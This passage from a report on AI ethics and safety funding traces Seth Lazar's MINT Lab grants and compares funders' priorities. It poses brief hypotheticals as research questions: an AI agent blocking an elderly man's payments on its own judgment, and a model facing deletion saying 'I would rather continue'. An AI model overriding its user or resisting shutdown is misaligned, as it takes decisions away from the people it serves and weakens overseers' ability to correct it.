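| 2023 | AI2050 | Normative Philosophy of Computing | US$50,000 | For workshops in Australia and overseas |
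| 2024 | OpenAI | Implementing a "Moral Conscience" for LLM Agents | US$50,000 | Nine to ten months from April 2024, four investigators |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund's donor-advised fund | Support for the lab | US$480,000 | General support |
| 2024 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | Language Model Agents and Society | US$999,986 | Project grant, November 2024 to November 2027 |
| 2024 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | A Conceptual and Practical Toolkit for Sociotechnical AI Safety | US$500,000 | Two-year project, postponed until Lazar's move to Johns Hopkins |

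The table uses the years Lazar gives, though some projects started later. Some of Lazar's amounts differ slightly from the funders', and in those cases the table uses the funder's. Lazar lists US$234,000 and US$999,886 for the two Templeton grants, and AU$495,000 for the Australian Research Council's part of the insurance project. The amount for that part is AU$496,042 in the council's *Socially Responsible Insurance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The amounts from the insurer and the university come from MINT Lab's *MINT Leads Successful AUD950k Linkage Project*, and those for the grand challenge and CSET come from Lazar.

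The research council's two grants have grown since it awarded them. CivicGraph's *Automatic Authorities* (2026), which copies the council's data, shows AU$1,082,198 for the fellowship, and CivicGraph's *Socially Responsible Insurance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows AU$534,504 for the insurance project. The Australian Research Council says its current figures include later changes such as indexing. The table lists the original amounts so that all ten grants are comparable.

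### Who paid how much

The next table converts Australian dollars at AU$1 to US$0.70, a round figure close to the average rate from 2019 to 2022. A rate of 0.65 or 0.75 would change each share by less than 1.5 percentage points.

| Funder | US dollars | Share without the grand challenge | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | 1,234,000 | 33% | 16% |
| Australian Research Council | 1,062,000 | 29% | 14% |
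| CSET | 500,000 | 14% | 7% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 480,000 | 13% | 6% |
| Companies (insurer, OpenAI, Google) | 305,000 | 8% | 4% |
| ANU | 70,000, or 3,920,000 with the grand challenge | 2% | 52% |
| Schmidt Sciences (AI2050) | 50,000 | 1% | 1% |
| **Total** | **3,700,000, or 7,550,000 with the grand challenge** | **100%** | **100%** |

The first column leaves out the grand challenge money, which paid for much of Lazar's early work on AI, and the second credits all of it to him, though nine other lead researchers also used it. Crediting him with an equal tenth would put the university's share at about 11%, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the research council would still be the two largest sources.

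The research council also added less to the lab than its share suggests, because a fellowship pays part of the holder's own salary. Templeton's money and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's gift therefore probably mattered more for hiring other people.

The AI developers, OpenAI and Google, together provided less than 2% of the money outside the grand challenge. Most of the companies' share came from the insurer. Google also employed Lazar as a visiting researcher one day a week for six months in 2025, according to his CV, a tie that the grant figures don't include.

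### How each funder described the work

Lazar's first project for the Templeton World Charity Foundation is about the loss of moral skill, which the foundation calls "moral deskilling". The team would first diagnose the problem and then look for treatments. It would also argue that AI allows "moral upskilling", partly by freeing people for the most demanding parts of their personal relationships. For example, a nurse who no longer has to decide which patient to see first might have more time for a frightened family, but she might also stop noticing which patients are getting worse.

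The foundation announced part of the team's conclusion before the project began. Philosophers often have to state their expected conclusions when they apply for grants, because a reviewer can't judge a plan that only says they will "think about moral skill". Still, a hopeful conclusion about character suits a Templeton foundation well.

The fellowship's description focuses on power and emphasises the benefit to Australia. According to the summary in Daily Nous' *Mid-Career Philosophers Win ARC Future Fellowships*, AI faces "a crisis of legitimacy" because governments and companies use it to exercise power over citizens who are unsure whether to accept that power. Lazar promised to help launch a new field, the political philosophy of AI, and to make Australia a global leader in legitimate AI. He and the lab have since moved to the United States, which shows that a council can do little to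 keep the national benefit it asks applicants to promise.

The insurance project is the most practical of the ten. Insurance spreads the cost of bad luck over many people. If an insurer can predict almost exactly whose house will flood, the owners of those houses may face premiums they can't afford, and the cost is no longer spread. The Australian Research Council's *Socially responsible insurance in the age of artificial intelligence* quotes Lazar's warning that individual predictions could threaten "the social function of insurance". Whether people in safe houses should keep subsidising the others is a normative question.

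Insurance Australia Group paid 37% of this project's cash, and one of its employees, Chris Dolman, was on the team. The insurer had an interest in the results, since the project was meant to produce new approaches to pricing and claims. Lazar said the research should help people decide "when AI is not the answer", but a project designed with an insurer is more likely to improve AI pricing than to reject it.

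With the second Templeton project, the Templeton World Charity Foundation wants to find out whether designers can make what it calls "virtuous" agents, ones that "scaffold and enhance, rather than supplant, human agency". Much of the plan resembles the work of alignment labs. The team will study how well models can learn values from human or AI feedback, with particular interest in Constitutional AI, a method that uses written principles to help train a model. It will also develop tests of a model's ethical sensitivity.

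OpenAI's grant, which began seven months earlier, was for giving agents a "moral conscience". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's gift supports work on a similar topic. MINT Lab says this safety work deals with the direct risks of AI systems that operate "without immediate human supervision", of which agents are the most obvious example.

Suppose an elderly man lets an AI agent pay his bills, and the agent detects that he is sending money to a swindler. A researcher could study whether the agent recognises a moral problem (OpenAI's grant), whether it helps the man judge for himself or takes over (Templeton's), who gave it the authority to block his payments (the fellowship), and whether anyone could stop it if it blocked the wrong ones (the safety gift). A single paper could address all four questions, so the lab can keep a fairly stable programme while describing it to each funder in terms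 of that funder's interests.

This is honest as long as the lab does the work it promised, but it makes project titles a poor guide to what funders get for their money. For example, sorting the 2024 grants by title would separate "Language Model Agents and Society" from the safety grants, although its plan includes alignment research.

### Which came first, the question or the grant?

If a funder steered the lab towards a subject, Lazar's work on that subject should start after the grant or the funding call that led to the grant. The dates below come from Lazar's CV and MINT Lab's list of its work.

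| Subject | Early public work | Related external grant | Later papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and legitimacy | Talk on legitimacy and explanations, 2019 | ARC fellowship, announced 2021 | "Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation" (2024), "Governing the Algorithmic City" (2025) |
| Moral skill | Radio interview, "AI and moral intuition: use it or lose it?", 2019 | Templeton, listed 2019, started 2021 | "Attention, Moral Skill, and Algorithmic Recommendation" (2024) |
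| Insurance | Paper on which facts insurers may use in pricing, 2020 | ARC and insurer, 2022 | None in Lazar's list |
| Agents | Essay "Frontier AI Ethics", February 2024 | Templeton, November 2024 | "Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents", "AI Agents and Democratic Resilience" (both 2025) |
| Moral competence of models | No tests of models before 2024 | OpenAI, April 2024, and Templeton | "Discerning What Matters", "Beyond Verdicts" (both 2026) |
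| Sociotechnical safety | Article "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", July 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSET, 2024 | "Military AI Cyber Agents" (2025) |

These matches are based on subject and date, so they don't establish who paid for each paper, and it is often unclear which grant fits best. Lazar gave the talk on legitimacy at the Diverse Intelligences Summit in 2020, but the Templeton programme of that name funded the project on moral skill, which started in 2021. The published version fits the research council's fellowship better, but researchers in the university's grand challenge were already studying legitimacy when he first gave the talk.

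The case that funding did not steer the lab's research is strongest for its work on power and legitimacy. Lazar gave that talk at three universities two years before the council announced his fellowship. His *Automatic Authorities* (2024) has the same main title as the fellowship, but the lab dates the original version to February 2022, two months before the fellowship started on April 20, according to Australian National University's *Automatic Authorities*.

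The insurance project also grew out of earlier work. Lazar, Dolman and two colleagues presented their paper on pricing at a meeting of actuaries in 2020, and the same year Lazar took part in a workshop with the insurer on the ethics of pricing, so the company was supporting people it already knew. Lazar's list includes no later paper on insurance, perhaps because the project was meant to produce guidance and tools for the industry, though Dolman and the lawyer Kimberlee Weatherall presented the work to actuaries in 2023.

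Moral skill is harder to judge. The radio interview took place in the year Lazar lists for the Templeton grant, so he may already have been preparing the application. In the paper that best fits the project, Lazar and the philosopher Nick Schuster examine how recommendation systems affect people's moral skill by directing their attention. The foundation's description was broader, covering moral automation in general.

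Lazar's essay on agents came nine months before the grant. He argued that the social effects of language-model agents need ethical study before companies deploy them widely, which is close to the first phase of the Templeton plan. By then many researchers had become interested in agents, so a change in technology explains the new subject at least as well as funding does.

The tests of moral competence are the most likely case of a grant changing the lab's work. Lazar had been thinking about machine ethics since at least 2018, when he gave a talk called "Machine Ethics: A Solution in Search of a Problem". The title suggests he was sceptical. In 2024 he accepted OpenAI funding to help build a conscience for agents, with Daniel Kilov, Aaron Snoswell and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Kilov and Snoswell then wrote both papers on moral competence with him. Language models had improved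 enormously since 2018, which is a good reason to reconsider. But the grant also brought together the people who wrote the papers, and the work needed skills that a philosopher working alone seldom has.

All these comparisons leave out the university's grand challenge, which was already paying for Lazar's work on AI in 2019. Before 2018 he wrote mostly about the ethics of war and of risk. The research council gave him two grants for that work, AU$366,000 in 2013 and AU$335,000 in 2016. His first listed writing on AI, an article about driverless cars, appeared in 2018, the year he competed for the university's money. He may already have been turning to AI, so that the competition suited him, or the prospect of several million dollars may have encouraged the turn.

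If the university did steer him, it changed the topics he worked on more than the questions he asked about them. He organised a workshop on legitimacy and authority in 2013. In 2017 he published a paper on how people who believe in moral duties, and not only in good results, should make a series of choices under risk. His team later raised the same kind of problem about AI planners. A philosopher with no earlier interest in power or risk would probably have proposed a different project.

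The record is also incomplete because it lists only the grants Lazar won. If five funders had refused his proposal for a project on machine consciousness, the list would look the same. Funders could influence the lab's subjects through such refusals without ever asking it to change one.

### Two safety grants in 2024

The two grants for sociotechnical safety make up 48% of the money the lab won in 2024. Almost none of its earlier money had that label. The exception is a $10,000 grant from Google, which *Google Grant* (Lazar, 2023) describes as support for work on the social effects of language models. The lab's website gives it the same safety tag as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's gift.

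Lazar's interest in safety came before both grants. He began partly as a critic, but his emphasis had started to shift before the safety money arrived. In 2023 he and two co-authors published "Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?", which examined the case for putting existential risk ahead of nearer harms. That November the lab held a workshop on sociotechnical safety at Stanford, and by February 2024 Lazar was lecturing on what, if anything, people should do now about catastrophic risk. In 2025 he and his student Tim Dubber argued that autonomous military hacking agents create a credible path to catastrophe.

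The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave the lab an early "speculation grant", which a single speculator can approve, instead of selecting it through the fund's usual comparison of applicants. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, speculators had about $500,000 each on average in early 2025, so one speculator may have committed nearly a whole budget to the lab, or several may have combined theirs.

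The evaluators in the main round recommended a total of only $32,000 for the lab, one-fifteenth of the $480,000 it had already received, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The Main track recommended $4,000, the Fairness track $8,000 and the Freedom track nothing. The other $20,000 came from a simulated evaluator that averaged everybody's views. The fund subtracts early grants from the final recommendation but doesn't ask for money back, so the lab kept that money and got nothing more.

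The lab's $448,000 gap accounted for more than half of the total amount by which that year's speculation grants exceeded the evaluators' recommendations. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) estimates that the lab would have received no more money if the round's budget had been $5 million larger, and another $120,000 if it had been $10 million larger. This suggests that one or a few people connected with the fund valued philosophical work on safety highly, while most evaluators preferred other projects.

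The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that an earlier set of speculation grants had been chosen by individuals rather than by a committee reflecting the fund's values (*Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*). The system can still fund unusual projects that a committee wouldn't. It also gives influence to people outside the usual circle of safety researchers. By February 2025 Lazar, a philosopher who had questioned the urgency of preventing extinction, was one of about 40 speculators helping to distribute Jaan Tallinn's money.

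CSET, the source of the other safety grant, is a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and national security. Open Philanthropy paid for most of its launch in 2019, but it isn't a safety funder in the strict sense. CSET's *Foundational Research Grants* describes a programme that funds mostly technical work on the long-term security implications of AI.

Lazar's grant probably came from a 2024 CSET competition, since its title and date fit. CSET's *Call for Research Ideas* offered up to $750,000 per project for tools and frameworks to help developers and outsiders decide how to release powerful models safely. It accepted "non-technical analyses", so philosophers could apply, but it required more than commentary and judged projects by their connection to real release decisions. A philosopher who only wanted to know what makes a risk acceptable would have had to turn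 the answer into something a company could use. Lazar promised a toolkit that would be "conceptual and practical".

It is unclear whether the safety share will keep growing. Lazar's list, which runs into 2026, includes no new grant after 2024, so the increase consists of two awards in one year. The lab's current research themes, none of which has "safety" in its title, are normative competence, the governance of agents, and political philosophy for a world with very powerful AI.

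## Where do the two groups of funders differ, and where do they agree?

A Templeton foundation, a research council and a safety donor have all funded closely related research by Seth Lazar. The two groups therefore overlap in what they fund, even though safety funders start from the risk of catastrophe and the others start from character, public benefit or curiosity about minds.

### The funders side by side

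The table compares five funders and gives award sizes that a philosopher of AI could realistically hope for.

| | Templeton foundations | AI2050 | Research councils | Coefficient Giving | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | What minds are, and how AI affects character, creativity and faith | A 2050 in which AI has been hugely beneficial | Open questions in each discipline, and benefit to the country | Catastrophe from advanced AI | Human survival, along with fairness and freedom |
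| **Time horizon** | Mostly open-ended | Up to 2050 | Mostly present uses of AI | The next few years and their lasting effects | The arrival of advanced AI and the long run |
| **Whose interests count** | People as moral and spiritual beings, with some interest in other minds | Society as a whole | Mainly the country's own public | Everyone alike, often including future people | Humanity, and animals in one 2026 round |
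| **Output wanted** | Studies, tools for moral growth, courses, public events | Progress on one of ten hard problems | Papers, or tested applications in some schemes | Experiments, technical methods, policy work, new organisations | Working organisations and labs |
| **Disciplines invited** | Philosophy, theology and the sciences | Any, but mostly computer science in practice | Any, usually one at a time | Mostly machine learning, forecasting and policy | Any |
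| **Typical award** | $230,000 to $1 million | $300,000 to $1 million | About AU$720,000 in Australia | $100,000 to $1 million in one call | About $240,000 |
| **Who decides** | The foundation, often after a themed call | The programme, from closed nominations | Expert reviewers, sometimes a minister | One investigator and one approver | Recommenders, whose influence Jaan Tallinn sets |

The $240,000 is the median of the 88 recommendations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists for 2025.

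Coefficient Giving's staff think AI could transform the world within a few years, so their most urgent deadline comes long before AI2050's. Many of the Templeton foundations' questions have no deadline. The claim commentators often make, that safety funders care about the distant future and everyone else about the present, therefore no longer fits well.

A more fundamental difference is whose interests count. An Australian council can defend a grant by pointing to the Australians it would help, but a funder that gives everyone's interests equal weight has to explain why the same money wouldn't do more good in Kenya, or for people not yet born. This is one reason a council can consider a study of one city's welfare software excellent while a safety funder considers it unimportant, even if they agree on every fact about it.

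AI2050 is the hardest funder to place in either group. Its list of problems includes the control of very powerful AI, fair access and the meaning of life. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on all ten problems to try to bridge the field's factions. A list can include everyone's concerns without ranking them, but a funder with a fixed budget has to decide which to prioritize.

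The funders agree most about keeping people in charge. The Templeton World Charity Foundation wants AI agents that strengthen human agency, Schmidt Sciences asks which interventions preserve it, and safety funders want systems that people can correct or switch off. But the Templeton foundation holds that making moral decisions is good for the people who make them, while safety funders value human control mainly as a safeguard and could accept a more reliable one in its place.

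### Three questions, and who would pay for them

**Does a language-model agent reason well morally?** Suppose a landlord uses an agent to answer his email and has told it to put off all repairs until spring. In January a tenant writes that her heating has failed and that she has a baby. The Templeton World Charity Foundation would want to know whether the agent helps the landlord see what he owes her. A safety funder would care whether the agent behaves the same way when nobody is checking, and whether it accepts being overruled. A public funder interested in fairness might ask whether the agent answers tenants with foreign names as quickly as it answers others.

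AI safety funders are probably the best prospect for funding this work now. Resolution, which Coefficient Giving supports, is hiring philosophers for it. Schmidt Sciences covered part of the question in its 2026 call on trustworthy AI. The Templeton World Charity Foundation is paying Lazar's team until November 2027, but the programme behind many of its AI grants is ending. A research council would consider a proposal from any philosopher, but the chance of getting funded is low.

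The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also supported the Meaning Alignment Institute, which develops ways to find out what people value so that models can act on it. In 2024, all of the $145,000 came from recommenders who specialise in freedom. In 2025, most of the $149,000 came from recommenders who specialise in fairness. The same kind of work can evidently appeal to people with different priorities.

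**Could an AI system be owed anything?** Suppose a company plans to delete an old model, and the model outputs the sentence "I would rather continue." The John Templeton Foundation's project on whether AI can want something bears on whether that sentence expresses a desire of the model's own. Longview Philanthropy, the main safety funder of research on AI minds, is more interested in what the company and lawmakers should do while nobody knows. A philosopher of mind would therefore have a better chance of funding from Templeton, and a moral or political philosopher from Longview. Research councils could fund either kind of work, but they have seldom funded projects that mainly ask what an AI system could be owed.

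*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) contrasts debates about robots' rights with the harm that algorithms do in sentencing, hiring and credit. It calls on funding agencies to publish how much they give to each theme in AI ethics, so that outsiders can compare the money with the documented harm. Publishing these figures would be useful, but documented harm can't be the only standard for deciding what to fund. If AI systems have interests, hardly any harm to them has been documented, because nobody yet knows how to recognise it.

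**Who may rightly hold the power that AI gives?** This question has the widest support of the three. The Australian Research Council funded Lazar's fellowship on it, Canada's CIFAR awards include a project that would let communities steer a model's behaviour, and AI2050 lists how governments adapt among its ten problems. Safety funders support several governance centres. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation, all from the fairness recommenders, and $100,000 for the Plurality Institute, all from the freedom recommenders.

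The two groups tend to worry about different holders of power. Public funders ask what gives an agency the right to use an algorithm to refuse somebody's claim. Safety funders worry more that a company, a government or an AI system could gain so much power that nobody could take it back. A good theory of legitimate authority should cover both cases, so a political philosopher could apply to either group for funding without changing the question much.

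### Does attention to extinction take money from present harms?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, wrote that effective altruism was driving the research agenda in AI and creating a race to spread harmful systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls the general form of this complaint the distraction argument. According to this argument, talent, money and attention are limited, so devoting them to improbable future disasters takes them away from people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalised groups, and delays justice for those people.

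The most careful reply, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025), is by a group of mostly academic philosophers. It restates the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms.

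Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for either premise. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and may have caused the fear of extinction as well. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data may help people now but do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the paper's reasoning for themselves.

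An experiment supports part of this reply. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three surveys. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others covered its immediate effects or benefits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the result: headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, took the finding as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

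That goes too far, because the surveys measured what members of the public worry about after reading a headline, and a foundation's board might behave differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise lists funding and the setting of institutions' agendas among the open questions. None of the four effects that Swoboda and colleagues examine is about research grants, though they mention that organisations working on AI ethics have continued to receive funding.

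Whether funding for existential risk takes money from AI ethics depends largely on what the donors would otherwise have funded. Coefficient Giving grew out of work on evaluating charities, so if its staff stopped worrying about AI, much of its AI budget would probably go to global health or pandemics rather than to research on biased hiring software. But when a government agency has a fixed budget for AI, each dollar it moves to catastrophic risk comes from another AI project. Competition for people is also more plausible, because a graduate student who writes a thesis on the shutdown problem can't also be writing one on welfare algorithms.

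Some defenders of safety research also reject the idea that speculative risks deserve little attention. *Big bang, low bar* answers a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should look into it. This is a good reason to spend something on catastrophic risk, but it doesn't settle how much, which is what the two sides disagree about.

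Safety researchers, in turn, complain that engineers can't easily act on a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity", because it doesn't specify what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. Schmidt Sciences warned applicants against vague methods for a similar reason. The complaint is often fair, but a funder that insists on precision from the start will favour questions for which a measurement already exists.

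### What the two fields share

Roytburg and Miller also point out that the two fields often study the same thing under different names. Ethics researchers call for transparency so that people can understand decisions about them, and safety researchers study interpretability so that they can detect dangerous reasoning. Both need to know why a model produced a particular answer. People also need a way to check work they could not have done themselves, whether they want to hold somebody accountable for an AI system or supervise a system that outperforms them.

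Yet the researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. But the gap may be narrower than these figures suggest, because many researchers don't seem to belong firmly to either field. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had used vocabulary from both fields, although a single paper with one keyword from each list was enough to count.

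Open hostility is rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify 3,555 papers, about half from two ethics conferences and half from safety researchers. They found that 95.4% of the papers did not seriously engage with the other field. Only 32 papers rejected the other side's approach outright, most of them by ethics researchers, and another 59 connected the two fields.

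The two researchers checked 272 of the classifications by hand. At first they agreed with the model only moderately. They agreed more after reading the model's reasons, which may have swayed them. The exact number of bridging papers is therefore uncertain, but a few mistakes would hardly change the overall finding that people in the two fields mostly ignore each other's work.

The two fields overlap most directly on value alignment. About 31% of the papers that bridged the fields dealt with normative and moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the papers that ignored the other field. Typically, such a bridging paper takes a technique from safety research, such as training a model on written principles, and discusses whose principles those should be. None of the bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attacks, compared with about a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field.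 This is encouraging for philosophers who need funding, because the subject the two fields already share is a philosophical one.

### On whose terms is AI "safe"?

Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, published "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" in *Science* in 2023. According to Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they argued against a narrow technical approach to AI safety and wanted researchers to study AI systems as parts of the social systems around them.

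For example, engineers might make a bank's chatbot very hard to trick, but its safety for customers also depends on whether staff can overrule it, whether anyone reads complaints, and whether the bank has kept the employees who used to notice fraud. Somebody also has to decide which losses count as safety failures and which are just bad service. This is a normative decision that engineers have no special authority to make for everyone else.

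Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes how Lazar's lab and two Stanford centres brought safety researchers together that November with researchers on fairness, accountability and transparency. According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, much work on safety leaves out community advocacy groups. Participants also discussed how the public could stay involved with the rules that guide a model's training. Chatbot users have no obvious equivalent to the lawsuits and civil disobedience that citizens can use to challenge their constitution.

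The definition of safety also determines who can apply for safety money. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines where research on race falls under the definitions now in use. It counts work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats the bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced systems. It acknowledges that this rule makes its result partly true by construction, but a safety funder that sorted applications the same way would exclude the same work, whatever its quality.

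Others have argued for a wider definition. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) rejects any sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and other risks. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) warns that tying safety to extinction may drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may turn people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures. Canada has adopted a broad definition in practice, since the CIFAR awards for AI safety went to projects on persuasion, trust and public consultation.

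A donor who wants to prevent extinction could reasonably object that if "safety" covers every harm AI can do, they can no longer use the word to identify projects that reduce that risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour cooperation, say it is still unclear what "sociotechnical AI safety" means in practice and how it differs from other safety work. Lazar also stood to gain from a broader definition, because a safety donor funded his lab for this kind of research the following year. This does not count against the argument, which he and Nelson published before the grant.

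### A safety fund that pays for fairness

The clearest evidence of overlap comes from grants to university labs that work on fairness and responsible AI. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $365,000 for the computer scientist Emma Pierson at Berkeley, $326,000 for Brown University's AI Governance Lab and $163,000 for Sarah Brown's lab at the University of Rhode Island. In 2025 it recommended $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell.

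Brown is building a benchmark that tests whether language-model agents do data science fairly, according to the University of Rhode Island. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to clean its records before a study, and the agent deletes the record of every patient without an address. The study would then exclude most of the homeless patients, although nobody had asked for that. A benchmark could measure how often agents make such mistakes. Its designer first has to decide what counts as a fair analysis, so even a technical grant like this one pays for some normative work.

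Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* calls fairness and freedom a moral imperative in their own right and an "indispensable stepping-stone" to reducing future risks to humanity. It defines a society as fair when "morally arbitrary facts" do not avoidably determine people's chances in life, and as free when people can pursue their goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. The first idea is familiar from John Rawls, and the second from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which defines freedom as not being at another person's mercy.

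The fund set up separate groups of recommenders for the two values because people tend to associate one with the left and the other with the right, and it thinks a committee looking for consensus may therefore neglect both. The separate groups seem to have made a difference, since all the money for the four labs came from fairness recommenders and the others recommended nothing for them. The other recommenders may not have evaluated the three labs from 2024, which had no early grants to guarantee them a full review. Wang's lab did have an early grant, so it was guaranteed a full review.

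The four labs received just over $1 million in total, about 2% of what the fund recommended in those two years. The fairness recommenders' share of the total fell from 12% in 2024 to 5% in 2025, mainly because the other groups recommended much more. Applicants can still ask for a review by the fairness or freedom recommenders in the 2026 round.

It is also unclear how a benchmark for fair data science would help prevent extinction. Sharing AI's benefits might give people less reason to fight over it, and better tests for one kind of misbehaviour might help researchers test for others, but the fund doesn't spell out either argument. If fairness is worth funding for its own sake, it doesn't need such an argument, but fairness projects then have to compete with work on pandemics and rogue AI for money from a donor whose main concern is survival.

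Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who argue for connecting the two fields, were two of the three fairness recommenders in 2025, so they have already helped distribute the money. AI2050 helped pay for Kasirzadeh's part in their study.

### Questions that neither group funds much

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists for 2024 and 2025 contain more than 160 recommendations. These lists, the funders' recent calls, and the projects of AI2050's philosophers give a rough idea of which topics are missing. A recipient's name can reveal little about the work being funded, especially when the grant is for general support, so a topic that seems absent may only be rare.

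One such topic is how to divide the remaining work and the wealth that AI creates. None of the recipients' names refers to jobs, wages or the sharing of gains, and judging by the published descriptions, none of AI2050's eight philosophers has a project mainly about them, although AI2050 lists an economy that works for everyone among its ten problems. Economists can estimate how many people will lose their jobs to machines, but someone also has to ask whether those people are owed an income, another job or a share in the machines that replaced them.

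Neither group focuses on consent to catastrophic risk, either. Suppose a company believes that its next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a much larger chance of curing several diseases. Safety funders pay people to estimate and reduce the 1%. Public funders pay for research on consent and accountability in smaller decisions, such as who gets a welfare payment. None of the 2026 calls from Schmidt Sciences, the John Templeton Foundation, Longview or Coefficient Giving is mainly about whether the company may take that risk at all on behalf of eight billion people who never agreed to it.

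Both groups give little attention to people in poorer countries. Exceptions include the $369,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 for the ILINA Program, which supports African researchers, and Coefficient Giving's call on global health. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither fears about extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do in the global South.

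*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) estimates that funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development, most of it through about a dozen institutions. It found none that requires an independent evaluation as a condition of funding. Safety funders already pay groups such as METR to test the most advanced models, but a clinic in Malawi that uses an AI system for diagnosis needs a different kind of test and needs to know who is responsible for providing it.

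Studies of how people behave with AI are scarce partly because they are expensive. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that a purely computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of people using AI can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also reports that several past grant programmes mainly supported technical safety. Philosophers' claims about lost moral skill or misplaced trust need evidence about people, but a small grant usually covers only tests of the model.

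Research on the funders themselves is also rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that money may be one of the main causes of the hostility between the two fields, but they leave open how far particular sources of money encourage researchers to attack the other field instead of working with it.

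## Does the source of money change which questions philosophers study?

The two groups of funders favour somewhat different questions, but this alone doesn't show that their money changes what philosophers do. Anyone who thinks it does needs an argument like this one:

1. Funders differ in the questions they want to see answered.
2. Philosophers adapt their questions to the funders who might pay them.
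3. Without that money, philosophers would have studied the questions they now neglect.
4. Therefore, the source of money changes which questions philosophers study.

The funders' calls for proposals and grants support the first premise, though less strongly than their stated aims suggest. Coefficient Giving would be unlikely to fund a project on AI and religious faith, but several funders would pay for a study of whether language models reason well about morality.

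The second and third premises are much harder to test. Most of the good evidence comes from biomedical research in the United States, and some of it suggests that the conclusion could hold without the second premise.

### Selection and steering

Money can become linked to a topic through selection, where a funder picks people who already study a question, or through steering, where the money leads people to study a question they otherwise would not have. The second premise is about steering.

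In a hypothetical field of 100 philosophers of AI, 20 write about losing control of AI, 80 write about fairness, and each publishes two papers a year. A foundation concerned about loss of control then supports ten of them. If it selects, it gives ten of the 20 enough teaching relief and research assistance to double their output. If it steers, it persuades ten of the 80 to switch to loss of control, and their output stays the same.

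| | Before | After selection | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers working on control | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Papers on control | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Papers on fairness | 160 | 160 | 140 |
| Share of papers that are about control | 20% | 27% | 30% |

Papers on control rise by half in either case, so a critic who counts only those papers can't tell what the foundation did. The critic would have to check what the ten recipients published before the grant, or whether the number of fairness papers fell.

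In the example, selection made the literature on control larger even though nobody gave up a subject. It might also have led to less work on fairness, if the foundation would otherwise have spent the money there.

### What it costs to make a scientist change topic

The best-known estimate of how much money it takes to attract scientists to a subject they haven't worked on comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by the Harvard economist Kyle Myers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most academic biomedical research in the country, sometimes set money aside for a particular subject and invite applications. Myers based his estimate on these calls. He measured how closely each scientist's past abstracts matched the language of a call, and accounted for scientists avoiding competitions they expect to be crowded.

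Getting scientists to change research direction was expensive. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's direction by one standard deviation takes four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers calls this shift "a qualitatively small difference". ACSH, an American science advocacy group, compares it to asking someone who develops a vaccine against one virus to work on another virus with the same laboratory animal and approach.

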